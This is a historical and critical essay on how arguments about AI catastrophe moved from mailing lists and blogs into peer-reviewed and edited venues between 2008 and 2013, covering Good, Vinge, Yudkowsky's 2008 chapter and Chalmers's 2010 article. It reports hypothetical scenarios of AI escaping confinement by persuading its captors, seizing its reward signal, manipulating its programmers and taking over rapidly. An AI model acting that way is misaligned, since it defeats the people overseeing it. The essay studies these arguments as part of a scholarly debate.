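# Early peer-reviewed venues for AI catastrophe arguments, 2008 to 2013

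## The arguments before 2008, and the kinds of academic vetting

Arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe are decades older than the academic literature on them. The central concern is that machines might become able to improve their own intelligence rapidly, pursue goals that people do not share, and escape human control. Until about 2008, the people who developed these arguments presented them mostly in essays, on websites and on mailing lists. Over the next five years, some of the same people and a few established academics published them in scholarly venues. Oxford University Press published a volume with a chapter on AI in 2008. The philosopher David Chalmers published a long article in 2010, and 26 commentaries on it followed in 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also published a paper on the goals of intelligent machines in 2012. The significance of these publications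 depends partly on where the arguments had appeared before and partly on what kind of vetting each venue applied.

### Good's argument and Vinge's warning

Most of this literature goes back to one passage by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more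 probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something better than the best thing people can design. Because people designed the machine, it can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Good does not estimate how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and much of the later argument is about those questions.

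Good did not mean the paper as a warning. Its summary opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It then turns to a "subassembly" theory of how the brain works, because Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The condition about docility is the only hint of danger in the famous passage, and Chalmers and later the guest editor of the commentaries left it out when they quoted the passage.

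The argument also began in academic settings. According to Good's footnote, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, it grew out of talks at a University of California conference in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. The paper then came out in *Advances in Computers*, a scholarly book series, but academics mostly did not pursue the argument.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, turned Good's idea into a warning. He used the word "singularity" for it in a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, his first attempt at the subject in print according to Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Vinge (1993) then treated it in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He expected greater-than-human intelligence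 within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, and argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge's essay already contains much of what the later academic papers argue about. He held that no law could prevent the event, because every advance in automation gives such an advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He also thought confinement (keeping an AI system cut off from the world except through limited channels) would fail. He compared the AI to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.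 He did not expect built-in rules to work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would then favour the more dangerous versions. He considered human extinction one possible outcome. He allowed that the event might never happen, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of 1992 could have been as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain.

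These are analogies and sketches, and some scientists who noticed them were sceptical. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recall that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". They find Rees's scepticism perfectly reasonable because the ideas then had no formal framework or observations to support them.

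### Mailing lists, web documents and blogs

Through the 1990s, the main place to discuss these arguments was the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991 and drew people interested in radical technological change. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, credits it with hundreds of discussions that produced new ideas, which Bostrom and others later developed in public. He adds that subscribers had agreed to keep posts from before 1998 private, so scholars cannot cite them or use them to check who had an idea first.

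Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with no university training, came out of this milieu. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced a web page called "Staring Into The Singularity" to a mailing list and summed up its advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The page contained a compact argument about speed. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves AIs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series

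2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

adds up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite limit. Physics would stop the process long before that, as Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, pointed out, though perhaps not before it had gone far beyond human speeds. Chalmers kept this "speed explosion" apart from Good's intelligence explosion, because either could happen without the other. Yudkowsky's page forecast a singularity by 2021; he later marked it obsolete.

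In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a charity that first aimed to build safe advanced AI and later turned to the safety problem itself. It also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because, according to MIRI (2013), it had sold the Summit to Singularity University and people might confuse the two organizations' names.

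By then Yudkowsky had long since moved from his early enthusiasm for speed to a concern with the machine's goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, and which stay that way as they improve themselves. He ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would work for a while and then fail utterly. He also discussed a scenario that became a staple, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity on the way. He replied hopefully that everybody who hears the story recognises the outcome as unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might not need crude safety rules.

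*Creating Friendly AI* shows what the online literature was like. It runs to nearly 280 pages, and Yudkowsky coined so many terms that the glossary takes up more than forty pages. The Singularity Institute published it after drafts had circulated. Two sympathetic technologists supplied praise for the front page, and Yudkowsky invited comments from "the academic and futurist communities". He got feedback, some of it from capable people, but nobody could require him to answer it before publication. In 2004 he followed it with "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a proposal that a powerful AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Burden and colleagues note that he left open, among other things, how much agreement among people this would require.

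The discussion then moved to blogs. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts there became the basis for a new community blog, LessWrong, in February 2009, and some of its first users came from his mailing list, SL4. The period's most sustained disagreement about the speed of an intelligence explosion, which included the best criticism the idea had yet received, also took place on a blog rather than in a journal. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of posts in late 2008, with Hanson doubting that an AI could improve itself as suddenly as Yudkowsky expected.

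### The academic exceptions

When Chalmers surveyed the field in 2010, he found that academics had largely ignored it, and guessed that its "highly speculative flavour" had put them off. He listed the exceptions in a footnote: two papers by Bostrom (1998 and 2003) and works by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988 and 1998), Hanson (2008) and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2005). Hofstadter had also organised symposia on superintelligent machines, at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

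Not all of these people were trying to warn others about AI. Moravec agreed that AI threatened human existence but thought people should develop it anyway, since it might save them from other dangers. Hofstadter doubted forecasts that human-level AI was only decades away. Bostrom's 2003 paper, which includes the well-known example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, is six pages long and appeared in the proceedings of a small institute for systems research.

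Chalmers's footnote also mentions the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom founded it at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years, to bring together philosophers, mathematicians and others to work on large questions about humanity's future. The institute said it tried to shield its researchers from ordinary academic pressures. It closed on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

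The literature was small, as one reading list suggests. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short statement of the Singularity Institute's case, recommended six works to newcomers. Three were by Bostrom, and a fourth was an article on the economics of preventing human extinction from the journal *Risk Analysis*. The other two, both from 2008, were Yudkowsky's chapter in the Oxford volume and a conference paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro.

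### What "peer-reviewed" can cover

Texts reach academic print in several ways, but people often describe the publications on AI risk from 2008 to 2013 together as the peer-reviewed literature, which suggests a single procedure.

The most familiar kind of academic vetting is the ordinary refereed submission. An author sends a journal an unsolicited manuscript. The editor rejects the clearly unsuitable ones and sends the rest to outside experts, usually two or three, who stay anonymous and often don't know who wrote the paper. They recommend acceptance, changes or rejection, and the editor decides. If an article has passed this process, a reader can assume that a few specialists found it competent, reasonably new and aware of earlier work, but not that they believed its conclusion. Arguments about future machines are harder to vet because some of their premises are forecasts about computing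 or neuroscience. A philosopher can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but nobody checks the forecasts unless the editor also finds a referee for them.

Guest editors of special issues often invite papers and then send them to referees. The referees can be as rigorous as they are with unsolicited papers, but the editor has already decided that the topic and the author deserve the space. That decision is the hardest one for an unknown author with an unfashionable topic to get. Editors are also slower to reject a paper they asked for. Readers can rarely tell from the printed article whether it was invited.

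Solicited commentary is a still looser form of vetting. A journal prints a target article, asks people to respond to it, and lets the author reply. The editor judges that the commentators are worth hearing, but may check little beyond length and relevance. Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to the first set of commentaries on Chalmers, describes them in one place as solicited and in another as "invited and submitted", and does not mention referees. The format does publish criticism under the critics' own names, so readers can judge it. But the critics may already know the author. Chalmers thanks six people for comments on his article, and three of them (the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Drew McDermott, and Carl Shulman, a co-author of the Singularity Institute's 2010 statement) went on to write or co-write commentaries.

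The editors of an academic book choose the contributors and read the drafts. A university press will normally also ask outside readers to assess the proposal, and sometimes the full manuscript, but those readers are judging the book as a whole. If it covers asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, there may be no AI specialist among them. The press's imprint shows that it thought the whole volume worth publishing, but the editors' judgement matters most for any single chapter.

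Conference papers are the hardest to generalise about. In computer science, a programme committee reads full papers to a deadline, and the leading conferences can be harder to get into than journals. In philosophy, the organisers may see only an abstract. There is usually one round of review, with little chance to send a paper back for rethinking, and the committee of a young conference tends to consist of people who already find the subject worthwhile. Omohundro's paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Sponsorship is separate from review, and the NASA publication number on Vinge's essay does not mean NASA endorsed its forecast.

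The table lists the main publications by how they were published. Chalmers's 2010 article is listed separately from the commentaries on it, which did not appear until 2012. The second-to-last entry is another *Minds and Machines* paper, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, on confining an AI that only answers questions. The last is a Springer volume of essays on the singularity.

| Year | Venue | Author | Kind of gate |
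|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press) | Yudkowsky | Chapter in a book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković |
| 2008 | Proceedings of the first Artificial General Intelligence conference (IOS Press) | Omohundro | Conference paper |
| 2010 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Chalmers | Target article in a journal |
| 2012 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, two special issues | Authors of 26 commentaries | Invited and submitted commentaries; refereeing not documented in the guest editor's introduction |
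| 2012 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Chalmers | Author's reply to the commentaries |
| 2012 | *Minds and Machines* | Bostrom | Journal article |
| 2012 | *Minds and Machines* | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom | Journal article |
| 2012–13 | *Singularity Hypotheses* (Springer) | Various | Chapters in an edited book |

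## The AI chapter in Global Catastrophic Risks (2008)

In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, July 2008), Bostrom and Ćirković collected 22 chapters on disasters that could seriously harm people worldwide. The project goes back to a 2004 visit to Oxford by Ćirković, an astronomer at the Belgrade observatory. Yudkowsky wrote two of the chapters, one on AI and one on the biases that distort people's judgement of large risks.

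### The volume and its editing

The editors defined "global catastrophic risk" only loosely. Their definition excludes an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, but includes an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or an event that costs $10 trillion. Whether events between those sizes qualify is a matter of judgement. The most severe are existential risks, which threaten to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically.

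Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, counted 25 authors in the book. The judge Richard Posner wrote about cost-benefit analysis, Peter Taylor of the Lloyd's insurance market about what insurers can contribute, and the physicist Fred Adams about the eventual fate of the universe. The last thirteen chapters each cover one danger. The AI chapter is grouped under "unintended consequences", between the chapters on pandemics and high-energy physics experiments. Appearing in the book put a writer with no university training and a post at a small charity in respectable company.

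The book also invited readers to compare AI with other catastrophic risks, which was hard to do. Bostrom and Ćirković wanted to treat the risks together because attention is scarce, and people who look at one danger at a time may fix on whichever is in fashion. The chapters on volcanic super-eruptions and large impacts cover events that happen roughly once every 50,000 years or less often. Yudkowsky had no comparable figure for AI. He wrote that AI was probably the hardest risk in the book to discuss, because there are no actuarial statistics for it and no well-confirmed physical model that could rule a catastrophe out. He thought this made AI more worrying. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats missing numbers as a sign of safety, but it leaves readers unable to rank AI against the other risks, which was much of the reason for covering them in one book.

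Martin Rees, who had been sceptical of Vinge and Kurzweil, wrote the foreword. He gave AI a few sentences and advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas that seem on the fringe of science fiction.

There is little public evidence of how the editors chose the chapters or who reviewed them. They write that they asked contributors to consider how each risk might develop over time, which suggests they commissioned the chapters. In the acknowledgements they thank the physicist Cosma Shalizi for a close critical reading of a complete draft and three people at the press for their help, but they mention no referees. A reviewer in *Nature* nevertheless called the book "a mine of peer-reviewed information", a phrase quoted on the Future of Humanity Institute's page for the book. The press may well have consulted outside readers, but there is no sign that a specialist refereed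 the AI chapter on its own.

The AI chapter did get informal criticism. The draft, Yudkowsky (2006), is dated 31 August 2006 and thanks thirteen people for comments, including Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, both of the book's editors, and Bill Hibbard, whose own proposal for safe AI Yudkowsky attacks in the chapter. The printed text is shorter and a little more cautious, but its argument is the same. It adds "probably" to the claim that AI is the hardest risk to discuss, and it changes the claim that people surely could not modify a superhuman AI without its consent to say that they are very unlikely to. It also omits Yudkowsky's remark that, as of January 2006, he knew of no major works to cite.

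The draft was already more than two months old when the blog Overcoming Bias began in November 2006, so the common account in which Yudkowsky first worked out his ideas on a blog and then took them into print is a simplification. The chapter grew out of the mailing lists and web documents of the preceding decade, and much of the blogging came while the book was in preparation. Readers could also see the draft before Oxford published the book, because Yudkowsky (2007) offered it on a personal website under a licence that let anyone copy it unaltered.

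### Unfamiliar minds

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) fills pages 308 to 345. Yudkowsky begins by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He thinks AI got its reputation for broken promises because people easily believe they know what an AI design will do. Most observers took that reputation as evidence that the problem was hard, but Yudkowsky points out that making a star out of hydrogen is hard too, and astronomers have no reputation for promising to build stars and failing.

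Yudkowsky recommends reading his other chapter first. It reviews the psychology of bias that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky pioneered, and starts by observing that few people would knowingly destroy the world, so a catastrophe by mistake is more worrying. Many biases grow stronger when information is sparse, and there is very little information about future AI. One bias directly relevant to the AI chapter is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one, although adding details can't make a story more probable. Yudkowsky mentions this danger before telling his own story of how an AI might gain power. Knowing about these biases doesn't settle who is right about AI, however, because people can be overconfident whether they are alarmed or complacent.

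Yudkowsky gives anthropomorphism more space than any other bias in the AI chapter. Human minds are much more alike than people notice, because complex adaptations have to be almost universal within a species. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the members of a species carry each one independently, only 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) will have the whole adaptation, so natural selection can't build on it until nearly everyone has the parts. People evolved to predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, and they still do this where it doesn't work. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which people heard stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When they answered questions about the stories or retold them, they still treated Uncomp much like a person.

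AI systems need not share any of that machinery. Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with humans as a tiny circle in one corner, and adds that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. So we can predict very little about what something will do just from knowing that it is intelligent.

That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't establish that AI is likely to be dangerous. Engineers don't pick designs at random. They choose and test them, and may build them from human examples, so the proportion of conceivable minds that would harm people is weak evidence about the minds engineers would build. Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He notes that no method can predict the behaviour of every possible program, but engineers make reliable chips because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. He sees the task as picking one powerful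 system whose good effects somebody can justify in advance. He fears that researchers will accumulate working algorithms without understanding the combination, and believe for no good reason that the result will be friendly.

### From what an AI could do to what it would do

Yudkowsky also argues that people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them think of Einstein rather than of humans in general. They then say that intelligence is no match for a gun, overlooking that human intelligence produced guns. The gap in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between an amoeba and a human.

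Yudkowsky argues that an AI's power isn't enough to predict what it will do, and he calls overlooking this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. His example is the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This doesn't follow unless the superintelligence would also want to bake them. He finds the same gap in the argument that people shouldn't build AI because it could wipe them out, and in the argument that they should build it because it could cure diseases.

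Since even "wanting" is a human notion, Yudkowsky replaces it with the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that can find the rare arrangements that meet some target among a vast number that don't, and so steer the world towards it. His example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any single turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. In the same way, someone who knows a chess master's aim can predict a win without predicting the moves. The designers of a very capable AI would also have to give up predicting what it does step by step, so the outcome would depend on its target.

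This definition lets us discuss AI without attributing feelings to it, but it doesn't establish what an AI with a poorly chosen target would do to people. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would neither hate nor love people, but could use their atoms for something else. This is a claim about motive as well as capability, because it assumes that the AI has some use for nearly all the matter within reach, which isn't true of every possible goal. By Yudkowsky's own standard, this assumption needs an argument, but he mostly takes it for granted in the chapter. Omohundro and Bostrom later tried to supply one.

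The cheesecake fallacy works well against a common objection to Friendly AI, that any sufficiently powerful AI would rewrite its own code and remove its constraints. Being able to change one's goals isn't a reason to do it. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people don't die. An AI might still change its goals by accident, and for this problem he looks to how engineers verify computer chips, with people guiding a formal proof and software checking each step. A machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. He suggests, only as a possibility, that an AI could both guide and check such proofs, and so stay stable through many rounds of changes to itself. Even if this worked, a proof would show that the new code has the same target as the old, and somebody would still have to choose that target correctly.

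### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky divides failed attempts to build beneficial AI into philosophical failure, which is trying to build the wrong thing, and technical failure, which is building something that doesn't work the way its makers think it does.

His example of philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism, or any other political system the programmer favours. Early communists, he says, were mostly idealists who were mistaken about what their system would do for people. An AI with that system as its goal couldn't correct the mistake, because its programmers would have specified the means and left out the end it was supposed to serve. By contrast, an AI built before Copernicus could stop believing that the Sun orbits the Earth, as long as its programmers understood how to reason from evidence.

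Yudkowsky's example of technical failure is a 2001 proposal by Hibbard. Hibbard wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and engineers to hard-wire the results into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky responds with a well-known story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then classified another 50 of each perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. An AI that had learned to value smiling faces might similarly turn out to value tiny molecular pictures of smiles, and a superintelligence could fill the galaxy with them.

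Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that the tank story may be apocryphal, since he couldn't find a first-hand report. His argument doesn't depend on the story, because a system can match all its training examples and still have learned the wrong rule. He also gives a reason to expect the error to show up late in an AI. During development, the machine can only please people by doing the tasks they set. Once it is much more powerful, it can produce smiles by other means, and by then its makers may be unable to change it.

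Hibbard read the draft and replied, in an objection Yudkowsky reports in a separate footnote, that the tank analogy doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, where a system learns from rewards. In Hibbard's own two-layer model, people's expressions of agreement train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognises reinforces its actions. This is a real difference, because people would keep correcting the classifier instead of freezing it after training, but their corrections help less once the machine is smarter than they are. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere in the chapter that programmers can't rely on a reward button that a smarter AI could take from them, and a machine might similarly gain control of people's expressions of agreement.

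Yudkowsky argues that an AI might understand perfectly well what its programmers intended and still have no reason to act on it. Readers often object that the AI would surely know when its code didn't match what people meant. But the AI doesn't review its code and send it back if it is wrong, because the code is the AI. Making the AI care about its programmers' intentions is a further engineering problem, and attempts to solve it can fail in their own ways. For instance, if the programmers defined success as their own satisfaction with the code, the AI might rewrite their brains to make them satisfied.

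### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky thinks an AI might improve too quickly for people to correct it, which would make these dangers more alarming. He builds on Good's argument about machines that design better machines. People accumulate knowledge, but their brains are much the same as they were 10,000 years ago, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements. Some people doubt this because AI research is slow. Yudkowsky responds with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which took far longer to build than its chain reaction took to grow once it became self-sustaining.

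In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago was stacking uranium and graphite in a squash court. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. It grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December his team drew out the last control rod in stages. The radiation rose and levelled off after each stage until mid-afternoon, when it kept rising. By then *k* was 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes.

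The doubling time depends on how long a generation of neutrons lasts. Every 100 fissions release 242 neutrons almost at once, within about 0.0001 seconds, and another 1.58 after ten seconds on average. The mean delay is therefore

(242 × 0.0001 + 1.58 × 10) / 243.58 ≈ 0.065 seconds,

which Yudkowsky rounds up to a tenth of a second. Two minutes then contain 1,200 generations, and

1.0006¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.

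The few slow neutrons made the pile controllable. If it had reached the same *k* on the fast neutrons alone, 1,200 generations would have taken 0.12 seconds, and the intensity would have doubled about eight times a second. Physicists call a reaction that sustains itself without the slow neutrons "prompt critical".

Yudkowsky draws two lessons from this. One is that the speed of research on a process is no guide to the speed of the process. Fermi's team took a long time to build the pile, but once it was running, events followed the timescale of neutrons. The other is that a small difference can decide everything. If one improvement to an AI leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, the total is

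1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667,

and then progress stops. At 1.0006 the sum has no limit. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily, so steady progress by AI researchers could also end in a sudden jump.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what would happen if an AI behaved like the pile. Every neutron in a reactor counts the same, whereas improvements to an AI differ in size, and the easy ones may come first. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.0006 more, but each of those is worth 1 per cent less than the one before. Each generation then adds about 0.9906 times as much as the last (1.0006 × 0.99), and the total gain levels off at roughly 106 times the first improvement. So the number of improvements can grow without limit while the AI's ability does not. Some improvements might also need slow experiments or new hardware, which would limit the rate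 of progress however fast the AI thinks.

Fermi could calculate *k* before he finished the pile, but nobody could do this for an AI in 2008. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as a set of open questions, and those questions have persisted. The argument in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* depends heavily on whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Researchers could try to measure this version of the threshold question. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, draws a different lesson from the reactor. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, or fourteen doublings, and it grew about 16,000-fold. Nobody was hurt because he had understood the process in advance,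 and nobody understands AI nearly so well. This version of the analogy is easier to defend because it doesn't require anyone to know *k* for an AI.

Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump in AI intelligence. Evolution improved the brains of human ancestors gradually, but humans went from caves to skyscrapers within a few tens of thousands of years. (Knowledge passed down between generations could explain much of this without a jump in brainpower.) A promising prototype might also attract enough money to buy a thousand times as much computing power. Yudkowsky doubted that this would make an AI a thousand times as intelligent, but noted that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains.

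Yudkowsky then considers how fast a mind could run. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person is physically possible and would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds. In his best-known scenario, such an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom molecules from laboratories by courier and uses them to build molecular machinery, all within about a week. He says that he only imagined this route and that a smarter mind might find a better one.

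### Who has to cooperate

Yudkowsky judges plans for reducing the risk by how many people have to take part. Some plans, such as giving up AI altogether, fail if a single group refuses, and he considers these impossible. "Majoritarian" plans need most people to go along. A law requiring researchers to publish their safety methods, for example, could do some good even if a few ignored it, but winning such laws can take decades of campaigning. "Local" plans need only a concentrated effort by a few people. He observes that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but still vastly easier than achieving a global political change.

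Whether a majoritarian plan is good enough depends on how much damage one badly built AI can do, which is outside anyone's control. If AIs improve slowly, a friendly majority could restrain the rest. But if they improve suddenly, there may be a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind passes some threshold first. Humans, for example, had only a small evolutionary lead over chimpanzees but ended up with all the technology. If there is such an effect, somebody has to build a Friendly AI at the first attempt, before anyone builds one to a lower standard.

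Yudkowsky planned for this harder case because he thought people could switch to a majoritarian plan without loss if no jump came, whereas a plan that relied on slow progress would fail catastrophically if one did. It is doubtful that people could switch without loss. A team that believes the first AI will decide everything has a reason to hurry and keep its methods secret, as do rivals who believe the same. If progress then turned out to be slow, the race might already have destroyed the trust that a majoritarian plan needs.

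Yudkowsky expected little from controls on hardware. He considered faster computers a net harm, because they reduce the understanding needed to build an AI without making it any easier to build a Friendly one. Still, he declined to argue for limits on supercomputers in AI research, since the raw materials were already in everyone's wristwatch and dishwasher and only knowledge was missing. This argument has aged badly now that companies train the most capable systems in enormous data centres, the kind of large, visible installation he thought AI would not need.

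His account of the research field has held up better. In the draft, he noted that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed language, creativity and self-improvement among its topics but didn't mention safety. He suspected that researchers in 2006 still avoided the subject because of their field's broken promises, since anyone who worked on Friendly AI seemed to be claiming to have an AI powerful enough to need it. One exception he found was the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which discussed Good's intelligence explosion and called for more research. He also worried that the field would perfect methods whose decisions even their makers can't explain, and then find that nobody could make them safe without starting again. He gave neural networks as an example, and they later became the basis of the most capable systems.

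### What reviewers made of it

Baum reviewed the book for *Risk Analysis*, a journal read by risk professionals. He called it "an invaluable resource" and particularly welcomed its coverage of "exotic" risks such as AI and nanotechnology, which had little institutional support. He also found some chapters clearly more authoritative than others, but didn't say which. Of the AI chapter, he reported only that AI is very difficult to assess and might eventually destroy humanity or, if it is Friendly, protect it from all the other risks. He didn't examine the chapter's reasoning, and could hardly have done so while covering 22 chapters in a few pages. Such limited scrutiny is a general drawback of publishing a new argument in a broad collection.

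The book's breadth could also count against it. The *Natural Hazards Observer*, as quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, called the volume "remarkably entertaining" and described it as "risk assessment meets science fiction".

The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the book's chapter on totalitarianism, said on the blog Econlib (2008) that the book had failed to scare him and that only nuclear war gave him pause. He wasn't sure that any of the other dangers, including AI, threatened his readers more than air travel does. He still thought such risks were worth studying. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion, so a chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing the risk would be worth $70,000. But he gave no reason for rating the risk from AI so low. A commenter replied that death from AI or nanotechnology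 seemed orders of magnitude more probable than death in a plane crash, and that extinction would also deprive humanity of a future of perhaps billions of years. Both estimates were guesses, since neither Caplan nor the commenter discussed whether an AI could improve itself quickly.

Peter McCluskey, one of the thirteen people Yudkowsky had thanked, made the most specific criticism in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He called the AI chapter probably the most important in the book but found some of its claims about the speed of a takeover implausible. He didn't think this mattered much, because the argument needs only an important first-mover advantage, which in his view depends only weakly on speed. That seems too generous to the argument, because nobody can respond if a leading AI pulls ahead within a week, whereas over five years competitors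 can copy its methods, governments can step in, and people can find and correct some of its faults. Hanson's objections to a sudden take-off, which he pressed against Yudkowsky later that year, concern the same step.

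## Chalmers's argument in the Journal of Consciousness Studies (2010)

David Chalmers wrote his 2010 article for philosophers and scientists who study the mind, whereas Yudkowsky had written for readers interested in catastrophes of every kind. Chalmers was then a professor at the Australian National University, best known for his work on consciousness. In the article, he asks whether an intelligence explosion will happen, how people might steer one, and whether a person could survive as a program on a computer. He turned Good's paragraph into a chain of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. He offered little new evidence that machines would become superintelligent.

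### From a conference talk to a journal

Chalmers recalled in 2012 that he had first thought about the idea in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. At the time he felt he had come up with it himself, though he later suspected that others had influenced him. In 1996 he argued for it on Australian television, in a discussion with the AI researchers Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat, and a year later he found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website.

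An invitation to the Singularity Institute's 2009 Summit, held in New York on 3 and 4 October, prompted Chalmers to develop the idea. The institute billed him alongside Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, as McCabe announced in *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009). At least some of the audience liked the talk. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, called Chalmers the star speaker of the first day.

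Over the following year he spoke about the same material at West Point, at four universities in New York and Australia, and in Delhi, Tucson and Oxford. Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010) advertised the Oxford talk for 10 May. He also put a draft online. In his announcement, which the blog post *David Chalmers* (2010) reproduces, he described himself as "still an amateur on these topics" and asked for feedback. At least one detail changed before publication. The draft dates Vinge's introduction of the word "singularity" to his 1993 essay, and the printed article correctly dates it to 1983.

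The article is on pages 7 to 65 of the journal's volume 17, issue 9–10. ANU's catalogue lists it as peer-reviewed but doesn't identify the reviewers. Philosophers, military cadets and singularity enthusiasts had heard the argument before it was published, and they probably raised a wider range of objections than two or three referees would have.

Chalmers claimed no originality for his main themes, which he said others had discussed many times, mostly outside universities. He wanted to examine and perhaps strengthen their foundations, and to bring them to academics' attention. In 2012 he described this as putting the discussion on a "more rigorous analytic footing". He thought people could reason about speculative outcomes with some rigour if they wrote out the premises, because opponents could then see which premises they had to deny and what would follow from denying them.

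### Terms, time frames and defeaters

Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He assumes for now that some measure can assign every system an intelligence value. He treats speed separately, so a machine that does the same thinking faster doesn't count as more intelligent.

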